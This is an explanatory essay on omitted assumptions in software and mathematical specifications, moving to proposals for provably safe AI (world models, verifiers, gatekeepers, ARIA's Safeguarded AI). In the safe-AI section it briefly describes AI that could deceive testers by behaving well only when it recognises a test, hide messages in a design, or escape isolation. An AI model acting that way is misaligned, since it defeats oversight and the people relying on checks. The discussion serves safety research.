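Omissions are harder to find when the specification has no terms for what is missing, even if it determines every output. Suppose a password checker must return "yes" if and only if the password matches, so each input has exactly one correct answer. A program that compares the letters one by one and stops at the first mismatch satisfies this specification, but it takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right, and an attacker who measures the time can guess the password letter by letter. DafnyCert compares the returned values and the data that a method changes, so it treats two programs that differ only in timing as the same. Mutating a specification that never mentions time is also unlikely to introduce it. IronFleet's specification, by contrast, included requests and the counter, so a changed program was able to expose the missing rule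 about repeated requests.

### Asking people what they meant

Lahiri argues that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct, so the practical aim is to ask the user good questions. TiCoder, which Lahiri describes, generates several programs from one request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. Given a request for the shared elements of two lists, it shows the user a test in which the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2. A user who rejects this test has stated that the result should contain no repeats. In a small study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. But if all the programs share an assumption, their outputs won't differ because of it, so the user won't see a test that raises it.

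Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, look for omissions in ordinary written requirements. They define the hidden assumptions of a requirement R as

A(R) = W(R) \ E(R),

where W(R) is everything a competent software architect would have to take as true to implement R correctly, and E(R) is the part that R states. The first stage of their system picks out the words that leave most open, such as "quickly" in "the system shall respond quickly". A language model then proposes the assumption behind those words and what would go wrong if it were false. A human analyst chooses among the suggested clarifications, and the system rewrites the requirement.

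Singh and colleagues collected 312 requirements and marked 847 hidden assumptions in them. Of the assumptions their system reported, 81% were correct, and it found 78% of those it should have found. These figures measure agreement with human judges, so an assumption that nobody recognised doesn't count as a miss. Starting from vague words also makes it harder to find the omissions this report covers. "The store returns the last value written" contains no vague word, and neither does Jackson's sentence about the lift positions in which the sensor is on.

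### Specifications written by language models

If language models write specifications as well as code and proofs, what gets left out also depends on them. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested model-written specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They compiled each specification into a program that accepts or rejects concrete cases, then ran it on the official tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's solutions. In one of their examples, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that accepts any position of the number is too weak, because in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 it accepts the last 20 as well as the first. Another specification omits the requirement that the input be sorted.

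The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. Agarwal and colleagues also found that a language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that their tests caught. The tests also miss some failures, and the measured success rate fell as the team added more tests.

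Specifications written by people aren't a safe standard of comparison. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems in Lean, each with a human-written reference specification. A model passes the specification test by writing its own specification and proving it equivalent to the reference. When AI agents couldn't complete this proof, they had to explain why, and through these explanations they flagged 80 of the 161 references as wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. Earlier work that tested the specifications on generated inputs had flagged 18 defective entries.

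Equivalence to a reference was also a poor test of the agents. For 13 more problems, the agent's reading differed from the reference, but both were defensible. Over several attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that the audit judged valid for 98.8% of the problems, but it could prove equivalence for only 41.6%. Two self-contradictory specifications would pass an equivalence test, because neither accepts anything. The validity judgements are less certain than the 80 confirmed errors because the agents themselves made them, though the researchers inspected Claude's work.

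Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, combined several of these methods for 500 real software faults. Each specification had to pass a series of gates:

- The repaired code must satisfy it, and the original faulty code must not.
- Small mutations of the repaired code should fail, although a few may survive.
- Language models acting as auditors try to construct a wrong program that satisfies it, and to find correct behaviour that it rejects.
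- Random and hand-picked inputs test every assumption about existing functions that the proof takes on trust.

The second half of the first gate takes little effort and is useful wherever a known fault exists, but it can't reveal a fault nobody has seen. Ma and colleagues also state that no gate can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informal intention.

Judged by ordinary tests, Claude Opus 4.8 repaired 85.0% of the faults. The figure dropped to 58.2% when auditors looked for further inputs on which its repairs failed and the official ones didn't. When the model was given a correct formal specification, it passed the ordinary tests on about 95% of the faults. Having it write its own specification first did not clearly help, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit.

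The specifications more often omitted behaviour than stated a postcondition too loosely. On average, 42.5% left out part of the behaviour that the repair had to change, while fewer than 4% allowed a wrong version of a function they did cover. Mutating the covered functions would not reveal these omissions. The audit figures should be treated with some caution because the auditors were language models too, and Agarwal's judge missed 26% of failures.

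### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover from Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of problem 124. The proof was correct, but the problem soon turned out to have an easier and a harder form.

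Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* sets out both in Lean. Choose different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/(3−1) + 1/(4−1) + 1/(7−1) = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. In the easier version, 1 counts as a power of each base. The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, excludes 1 and requires that the bases have no common factor. This requirement is necessary when 1 is excluded because, for example, sums of powers of even bases are always even.

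Allowing 1 makes the problem short work. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, so that the problem followed from a known result called Brown's criterion. Write all the powers in increasing order. If the list starts with 1, and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. To check this for an entry N, let dᵐ be the first power of d that is at least N. The smaller powers of d add up to

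1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (N − 1)/(d − 1).

The condition on the bases ensures that this adds up to at least N − 1 over all the bases, so the criterion holds. In the harder version the list starts at 3 or above, and the argument fails at the first entry.

It is less certain that Erdős intended the harder version. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion Nguyễn (2025) opened on a forum for Lean users, Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had proved a problem Erdős did pose, in two little-known collections from 1997. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, but called this "pure speculation". The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which Bloom takes as weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it.

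None of the automatic tests would have flagged the statement, because it is consistent and definite and matches a published source. People became suspicious because the proof was so short, just as a sudden jump in speed led a reviewer to read the code of the key–value store. Such signs help only someone who already has an idea of how hard the task should be. Baez, a mathematician, reports that Aristotle's proof of another problem, number 480, was trivial because of an error in the formal statement, which a comparison with Erdős's wording could have exposed. For problem 124, the missing conditions were in a different paper.

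## Why geometry could complete its list of assumptions and other fields could not

A list of assumptions is complete for one conclusion if the conclusion follows from it, which a proof checker can confirm. It is complete for a whole subject if it settles every question that can be stated in the subject's language. Alfred Tarski found a list that is complete in this stronger sense for a large part of geometry.

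### What Tarski proved

In *What Is Elementary Geometry?*, Tarski starts by defining the language. Its variables stand only for points. Besides the vocabulary of logic, it has two terms: "y lies between x and z" and "x is as far from y as z is from u". These are enough to describe lines, circles and triangles, because a fixed number of points determines each of them. For example, z is on the line through x and y if one of the three points lies between the other two.

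Twelve of the axioms are single statements, including Pasch's axiom and a version of Euclid's parallel postulate. The others are continuity axioms, which all follow one pattern. If every point that fits one description comes before every point that fits another on the way out from some starting point, then some point marks the boundary between the two groups.

One of these axioms repairs Euclid's first proposition, which needs the circles centered at A and B with radius AB to meet. On the perpendicular bisector of AB, points near the midpoint are less than AB from A, and points far enough up are more than AB from A. The axiom guarantees a boundary point between them whose distance from A is exactly AB. This point is equally far from B, so the circles meet there. The axiom is false in the rational plane, which has no point there.

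Tarski proved that for every sentence in this language, either the sentence or its negation follows from the axioms. The provable sentences are exactly those true in the ordinary plane with real coordinates. So Tarski's list can't be missing an axiom, because any sentence that doesn't follow from the axioms contradicts them.

A computer can therefore also decide whether any given sentence is true. A program could generate all proofs one after another until it reached a proof of the sentence or of its negation. Tarski's method instead translates the sentence into equations about coordinates and removes the words "some" and "every" step by step. For instance, "some number x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0, which no longer mentions x. According to Collins in *Quantifier Elimination for Real Closed Fields by Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition*, Tarski discovered this method in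 1930 and published it in 1948, but it needed too much computation to be practical.

The list is infinite, since each pair of descriptions has its own continuity axiom, and Tarski proved that no finite list could replace it. Any finite selection of the axioms is true in some plane where another axiom on the list is false. But a short rule generates the whole list, so a program can always tell whether a sentence is on it.

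### What the geometry leaves out

Tarski's result depends on how little the language can express. The language has sentences about polygons with seven corners, but none about polygons in general, and it can't describe the circumference or area of a circle. Tarski also considered a richer language, with variables for finite sets of points, that can express all of these.

The richer language can also define the whole numbers. If AB is the unit of length, a point P on the line AB is a whole number of units beyond A when some finite set contains P and, for each of its points other than A, also contains the point one unit further back. If P were 2.5 units along, the set would also need the points at 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and so on forever, so it couldn't be finite. Geometry already has ways to add and multiply lengths, so any problem about adding and multiplying whole numbers can be stated in this language.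 Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that no list of true axioms that a program can generate settles all such problems. Some mathematical subjects therefore can't have a complete list either.

Tarski's theorem also doesn't address whether physical space obeys the axioms. In the formal theory, "between" and "as far as" have no designations linking them to anything in the world. If someone supplies designations, for example by treating light rays as straight lines, the axioms become environment assumptions that measurements can refute. According to general relativity, mass curves space, so Euclidean geometry is only approximately true of it. The error is negligible in construction but matters when astronomers observe starlight passing close to the sun. Geometers could complete their list partly because they left physicists to determine whether the axioms describe physical space.

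### The qualification problem

Engineers who build systems that act in the world can't ignore that question. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, ran into the difficulty when trying to write rules a program could use to plan everyday actions. One of McCarthy's examples is crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However many conditions the rule includes, a reader can think of another, such as that the boat doesn't leak or that the river isn't frozen. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

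A missing qualification can be harder to detect than the gaps in Euclid, because the proof can still be valid. From the rule "anyone with a boat, oars and rowlocks can cross", a program can validly derive that a particular person can cross, but the rule is false because the boat may leak. Jackson's lift example has the same problem. "When the motor switches off under a rising car, the car rises another 8 inches" is true only if the brakes aren't worn, the car isn't overloaded, and so on.

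McCarthy's proposed solution, circumscription, lets a program assume that nothing is wrong except what its information implies. The program concludes that the crossing will succeed and withdraws this conclusion if it is told of a leak. People plan in much the same way, and it works well for planning. It is less suitable for a guarantee, because one new fact can remove the conclusion, whereas adding a premise to a proof that E and S entail R never does.

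Smith made a related argument about program verification in *The Limits of Correctness*. A correctness proof compares a program with its specification. Both are descriptions that rely on a model of the world, but the computer acts on the world itself. Comparing descriptions can't show whether the model fits the world, so a proof would not have revealed the moon's reflections at Thule.

### The argument that a richer model only moves the question

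An obvious response is to add the moon, the worn brakes and the leaking boat to the model. Krentsel and colleagues argue that this can narrow the model gap but can't certify that it is closed. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. A proof shows that a program meets its requirements in every situation the model includes.
2. To certify that the model gap is closed, someone must show that the model represents every condition in the world that could affect whether the system does what people intend.
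3. This is a claim about what the model omits or misrepresents, so reasoning within the model can't establish it.
4. Any fuller description of the world is another model, so step 3 applies to it as well.
5. Trying the system in the world can't cover every condition, because some are too numerous, slow, costly or dangerous to test, and others don't exist yet.
6. So in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify before deployment that the model gap is closed.

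They make a parallel argument about the requirement gap. People often discover what they want only when they see a case. A shop owner may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent pays out its first four-figure refund. Recording people's judgement of every possible case would require describing every relevant condition, which is the complete model again. Training a system to predict their judgements doesn't solve this, because two predictors can agree on every recorded case and disagree on the next one.

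Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for bounded problems, such as an 8-bit adder. Suppose the only requirement is that for any two integers x and y from 0 to 255, the output is (x + y) mod 256. For 200 and 100, the output should be 300 − 256 = 44. There are 65,536 possible pairs, and fixed rules of Boolean logic determine what the circuit does with each. We can then certify that both gaps are closed, but only for this property. Covering timing, power use, temperature or faults would require additions to both the requirement and the model.

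The exception works because the relevant world is, by stipulation, the Boolean rules. The model is identical to that world and so can't be inaccurate, and steps 3 and 4 no longer apply. The adder is then a mathematical object, like Tarski's plane. If "adder" means a physical chip, the exception no longer holds. A "1" on a wire then refers to a voltage, and somebody has to assume that the chip keeps its voltages within the right range. An engineer could test all 65,536 pairs on the chip in well under a second, but the results would cover only that chip at the temperature and on the day of the test.

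So the adder doesn't weaken the argument about physical systems, but that argument establishes only that some uncertainty remains, not how much. By the same reasoning, nobody can certify that the model gap is closed for a stone bridge, yet people reasonably trust stone bridges. The amount of uncertainty depends on other facts, such as how quickly the surroundings change and whether anyone is looking for exceptions, as thieves do with smart contracts.

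### Guarantees that don't need a complete list

The strongest reply to these arguments is that a useful guarantee doesn't have to list every condition. One way to avoid listing them all is to make conservative assumptions, which hold in more circumstances. In the lift example, the engineer can assume that the car coasts between 8 and 8.5 inches instead of exactly 8, since anywhere in that range it still stops within a quarter of an inch of the floor. The proof still works, and it now covers small variations caused by heat, dust, load or things nobody has thought of.

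In general, if E implies a weaker assumption E′, and E′ and S together entail R, then the guarantee based on E′ holds wherever the old one did and possibly elsewhere. Protocol researchers use the same idea when they assume an attacker who controls the whole network, but some requirements then become unprovable, such as that a protocol finishes. A conservative assumption also helps only with what it covers. Making the attacker stronger would not have revealed the Wi-Fi attack in a model that left out key installation.

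Engineers can also change the world to fit the model. Rails in a lift shaft keep the car moving vertically, so the designer doesn't have to consider every direction it might swing. For software written by AI agents, Krentsel and colleagues recommend isolation that blocks every connection unless someone has allowed it, so the operator has to list only the permitted destinations, not every dangerous one. This still assumes that the isolation works, which was false in the evaluations that reached real systems in July 2026. But people can test this one assumption in advance, which is easier than predicting everything a program might do on the open internet.

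Some assumptions can be checked while the system runs. Krentsel and colleagues propose monitoring every important assumption that can be observed and planning a response to each alert. A lift could measure how far the car coasts at every stop and go out of service when the distance reaches 8.4 inches. If the brakes wear gradually, this happens before the step at the floor exceeds a quarter of an inch, even if nobody knows why they are wearing. This works because a lift can respond safely by stopping, which an aircraft in flight can't do. Krentsel and colleagues also warn that monitors based on the written requirements and model may inherit their omissions, so they recommend independent measurements as well.

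These methods largely solve the qualification problem when a single measurable quantity captures the effect of many causes. For example, one limit on coasting distance replaces an endless list of things that can happen to brakes. The methods don't refute Krentsel and colleagues' conclusion, because somebody still has to realise that coasting distance matters.

### A stated premise that turned out to be false

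Stating an assumption is useful even if it is false, as theoretical computer scientists found in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a given formula is true. Each clause contains three variables or their negations. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

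Nobody could prove ETH, but researchers accepted the risk and derived many results from it and from a stronger version, SETH. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

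On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that replaces the exponent cn with one that grows like n log log n / √(log n). Its ratio to n shrinks towards zero, so for any positive c it is smaller than cn once n is large enough. ETH is therefore false, and so is SETH, which implies it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, and both companies supplied Lean proofs.

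Fortnow could list examples of affected results in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) two days after OpenAI's announcement, because each result is stated with ETH or SETH as a premise. One concerns finding k people in a network of n who all know one another. Trying every group of k takes roughly nᵏ steps, and if ETH is true, no algorithm is substantially faster. That theorem is still correct because it is conditional on ETH. Its conclusion may also be true, as Fortnow points out, but it now needs other support.

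Two other assumptions turned out to be false at about the same time. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that no algorithm could solve it in n^c steps for any fixed c below 2, but Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992. In the blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch counts around 15 to 20 problems that researchers had shown to be equivalent to 3SUM, all of which now have faster algorithms too. He suggests replacing the 2 in the assumption with 1.5, and the known equivalences would carry this weaker limit over to the other problems. The second of the two assumptions concerned finding shortest paths in a network. Gasarch had just published a textbook of more than 500 pages with a chapter on each of the three assumptions, and *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi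 have written a book that is a sequel to Garey* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes those chapters as obsolete.

Because ETH was precise, people could also work out how much its failure matters in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So the algorithm doesn't make 3-SAT easier for existing computers, although every result that assumed ETH has lost its premise.

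Nobody can list everything that depends on an unstated premise. To learn that only two propositions in Book I need the axiom about intersecting circles, Beeson and colleagues had to rework the whole book. Once the premises are in a formal system, finding such dependencies takes almost no effort. Lean, for example, has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The assumption behind Balancer's rounding, that a pool's balances are always large compared with one unit, had no name and appeared in no specification. People could find the exchanges that had copied Balancer's code, but they could not search for other programmers who had made the same assumption independently.

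A stated premise can also get lost when people repeat a result. Fortnow's 2016 post was a reply to the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who had criticised press reports that oversold theoretical results. One such report claimed that nobody can improve the standard method for computing edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one text into another. The theorem behind that claim assumes SETH, but a reader who knows only the press version has no reason to connect the claim with the events of October 2026.

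## Proposals to prove AI systems safe and the dispute over their premises

Some researchers want to prove that AI systems are safe, using a formal model of the world they act in. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call these approaches guaranteed safe AI. They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful systems, because testers can miss serious failures and a deceptive system could behave well only when it recognises a test.

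### World model, safety specification and verifier

The proposal adds three components to the AI system itself:

- A world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns what may happen next, with probabilities. Where nobody knows a probability exactly, it can return a range.
- A safety specification takes the world model and the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and assigns them a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt.
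- A verifier calculates or bounds that number, ideally with a proof that other people can check. The system passes if the result is within a permitted range.

Suppose a robot carries supplies along a hospital corridor, and at least 99% of its trips must be free of collisions. Nobody knows exactly how often people step out of doorways, so the world model allows any probability from 1% to 5% per trip. A fast robot hits everyone who steps out, so the verifier returns a range of 95% to 99% and rejects it. A slow robot stops in time nine times out of ten, so its range is 99.5% to 99.9% and the verifier accepts it.

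In Jackson's terms, the world model is E. The safety specification is a requirement R, despite its name, because it concerns outcomes in the world. The verifier has to show that R follows from E and the behaviour of the AI system.

A background assumption can enter at each point. The corridor model may leave out wet floors, where the slow robot can't stop in time. The specification doesn't require the robot to deliver anything, so a robot that never moves fully satisfies it. The verifier may have checked a different version of the software from the one the hospital runs. Designations can also cause trouble. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that neural networks could recognise concepts that are hard to define by hand, but "person" in the proof would then mean whatever the network labels a person, which might not include a patient under a blanket.

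Their definition also says the world model should cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that it does in an open world.

### When the world model is uncertain or wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect a perfect world model. They rank the options from a trained black-box simulator, which offers little assurance, up to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such models among its research areas but notes that they remain hard to construct. One system can combine several levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend allowing a set of possible behaviours, since a model that predicted human behaviour accurately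 would be an artificial general intelligence.

They also show how to allow for error in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. ε can't come from the model, so it is another assumption about the environment, and it is hardest to estimate for situations that haven't occurred yet.

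One proposal is to disable the AI and hand control to a backup if observations contradict the world model while the system is running. In a self-driving car, the backup must be able to bring the car to a safe state. It has to meet fewer requirements and relies on weaker assumptions about the road. Operators can also approve the AI for a limited period and verify it again before renewing the approval, which keeps n small.

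*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that keep refining their world model as they act, and that detect and correct departures from their specifications. This could help when the world changes gradually, but it helps less when the first observation that contradicts the model is the accident itself.

### The critics' objections and the replies

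Andrew Dickson objects, much as Smith did, that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain faults in the program, but it guaranteed nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

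In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, similarly argues that somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality, so "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers did threat modelling directly, by asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that every strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that stating those beliefs in a world model lets regulators and the public challenge them. This is a good answer to the charge that the approach depends on assumptions, but a weaker answer to Hatfield-Dodds's alternative, because threat modelling also produces a list of assumptions and usually takes much less work. The proof does add evidence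 that the listed assumptions are enough for the conclusion.

Both critics also object to Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal to require a proof that machines that synthesise DNA can't produce anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do requires simulating a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Simulating a body would also require data about its initial state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

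Supporters reply that the machine could refuse any sequence that isn't on a list approved by a biosafety board. Proving that it does so requires no simulation of the body. But the 2024 paper also describes an AI that would use a model of how molecules cause disease to verify whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies to that version but not to the list, which leaves the biological question to the board.

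Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, replies more generally that a world model can be sound without being exact. Assuming a range of coasting distances for the lift applies the same idea. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview, Dalrymple gives the example of proving, without a weather forecast, that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find bounds that are both sound and useful for important safety properties. For example, a guarantee that tomorrow's temperature will be between −200 and 1,000 degrees is sound but too wide to be useful for planning.

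Hatfield-Dodds also points out that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but the proposal doesn't require a proof about the model's parameters. The AI can submit each output with a proof that the output meets the specification, and a much simpler program, called a gatekeeper, checks the proof before the output can affect anything. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no finite verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has. A gatekeeper can still be sound if it rejects whatever it can't certify, but it will then reject some safe outputs too.

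Dickson also objects that AI will help with proofs long before it helps with models and specifications. The first half of this prediction has come true, since AI has written cheap proofs for SymCrypt. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, Ammann describes a difficulty similar to the second half. She writes that as proving becomes easier, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still need to understand and audit.

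Dickson's last objection is that a customer can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them, let alone a chatbot on a distant server. Supporters propose addressing this with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann lists the problem among those that still need work.

### Which tasks are bounded enough, and is the guarantee worth its cost?

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one of several approaches, and Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a mixture of methods. The two sides disagree mainly about how many important tasks are narrow enough to specify.

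Ammann thinks the approach suits areas with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. The 2024 paper gives a wider range of examples, including translating computer code, household robots, medical advice and stabilising the climate. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, and the dangers of advanced AI to argue that they are necessary. This criticism fairly applies to the paper's examples. Success with a power grid would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that anyone can specify what counts as safe medical advice.

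Dalrymple has since suggested a demanding test for whether a task is narrow enough: it must have a single correct answer. Suppose a powerful AI designs a protective mask. The design could meet every safety condition and still carry a hidden message in its shape. The people setting the task would therefore add perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, such as preferring the smoothest surface, until only one design remained. The AI could then submit that design or nothing. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Dalrymple estimates that 5% to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify this tightly.

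That leaves most of the economy outside, and companies would have strong reasons to use less restricted AI there. Hatfield-Dodds argues that restricting AI to being a tool is unstable anyway, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing what it says. Dalrymple's original plan assumed that governments would coordinate to make everyone with enough computing power use AI safely. He no longer thinks this is politically feasible.

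Opinions also differ on whether a conditional guarantee is worth the effort. Dalrymple and colleagues expect much of the effort to be shared, because people could reuse a good specification and verification method for each new AI system. They also think proofs would help rival companies or countries reach agreements, since each could check the other's claims without having to trust it. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the plan to monitor the system undermines the claim, because nobody who believed the guarantee would need a monitor. That isn't quite right, since the monitor checks whether the premises hold, not whether the proof is valid. But the word "guaranteed" does make it easy to forget that the guarantee depends on those premises.

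The value of the guarantee depends on how much of the danger the model covers. If software causes a fifth of the failures, a proof about the software can prevent at most a fifth of them. In a data centre that must keep customers' programs apart, software may account for most of the danger, so the same effort could prevent much more harm.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in the sources discussed here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British research funding agency ARIA, first under Dalrymple and now under Ammann. ARIA (2024) planned three parts, covering tools for modelling and proof, machine learning to use those tools, and applications.

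In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that new models had repeatedly exceeded expectations, and that many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for would probably soon be available anyway.

ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The programme had thus relied on its own environment assumption about what AI companies would release. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely,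 so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

The results so far are mostly theoretical, and none yet demonstrates an advanced AI system controlling something physical with a safety guarantee. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple said that a mathematical account of world modelling, hundreds of pages long, was due in September, and that programmers had begun work on a database that checks proofs. Outsiders had no world-modelling tool to try, and he expected useful ones at the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish. One team had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. In 2026 ARIA also invited teams to verify security-critical software and others to attack it.

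The move to cybersecurity is sensible because verified software already has a track record there. In an earlier American programme, HACMS, verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. It is still unclear whether AI can make such work fast and cheap enough for much larger systems.

*Containment Verification* (2026), by other researchers, proves a narrower guarantee for AI agents than the one proposed in 2024. It covers what an agent can do through a checked interface, whatever the agent's aims. The theorem assumes that every outside effect passes through that interface, so it does not cover direct calls to the operating system or hardware faults. The proof also applies to a mathematical model of the program, not the running Python code. The paper reports that part of a safety condition can be vacuous and still pass all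 three of its checks, and it recommends an additional check for this.

### What people can prove about neural networks

Verification tools can prove some properties of smaller neural networks directly. A common one is local robustness, which means the network gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a particular input x₀. For a photograph, this might mean that changing every pixel by up to 1% never changes the label.

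One method calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. Consider a tiny network with a single input x:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x)
- h₂ = max(0, x)
- score s = h₁ − h₂

The network outputs "stop sign" when the score s is positive. For x₀ = 1 and ε = 0.1, x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so h₁ lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and h₂ between 0.9 and 1.1. The score is therefore at least 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7, which proves that the output is "stop sign" for every x in this range.

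For ε = 0.5, the same method gives a lowest possible score of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the proof fails. The network is still robust, because for positive x the score is 2x − x = x, which is at least 0.5. The method combined the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, although no single input produces both. Such a bound is sound but loose, and in large networks the looseness can build up from layer to layer. More exact methods need much more computation.

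Local robustness is also a weak specification. A network that answers "stop sign" to every picture is perfectly robust. The property covers only inputs near x₀, so it doesn't rule out mistakes on other pictures. It is useful only if small changes in pixel values are the changes that matter. A sticker on the sign may change a few pixels a lot and put the picture outside the inputs the proof covers.

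Many proofs also assume that computers calculate with real numbers. Computers usually run neural networks with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In the common 32-bit format,

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0,

because the format can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it down. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. A network adds up many numbers, and different processors may add them in different orders, so a score that is barely positive in theory can come out as zero or negative in practice.

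Hatfield-Dodds says that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions completely irrelevant. This is too strong if the proof leaves a margin larger than the rounding error. In the first example, the score is at least 0.7. If a separate proof shows that rounding changes the score by less than 0.001, the answer is still "stop sign". The full proof then has to include the rounding bound.

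Ammann hopes to use neural certificates for neural networks that control physical systems. Such a certificate can be a function that assigns a number to each state of the system, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If the number falls at every step until the system settles, the system is stable. An AI can search for a suitable function, and a simpler program can check it. For a power grid, the proof would still depend on a model of how the grid responds to the controller.

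### Behaviour documents in ordinary language

A third approach is to describe the desired behaviour in ordinary language and let the AI supply the background assumptions. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its models. Both contain firm rules, but they also explain aims and leave many cases to the model's judgement.

This approach relies on what language models learn from human writing. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Garriga-Alonso says that models trained on human text understand human values "fairly innately now". If so, nobody has to list every side effect an AI should avoid, such as a robot knocking over a vase. The documents can also cover honesty and manipulation, which *Containment Verification* excludes because its checks on actions don't assess what the AI's words mean.

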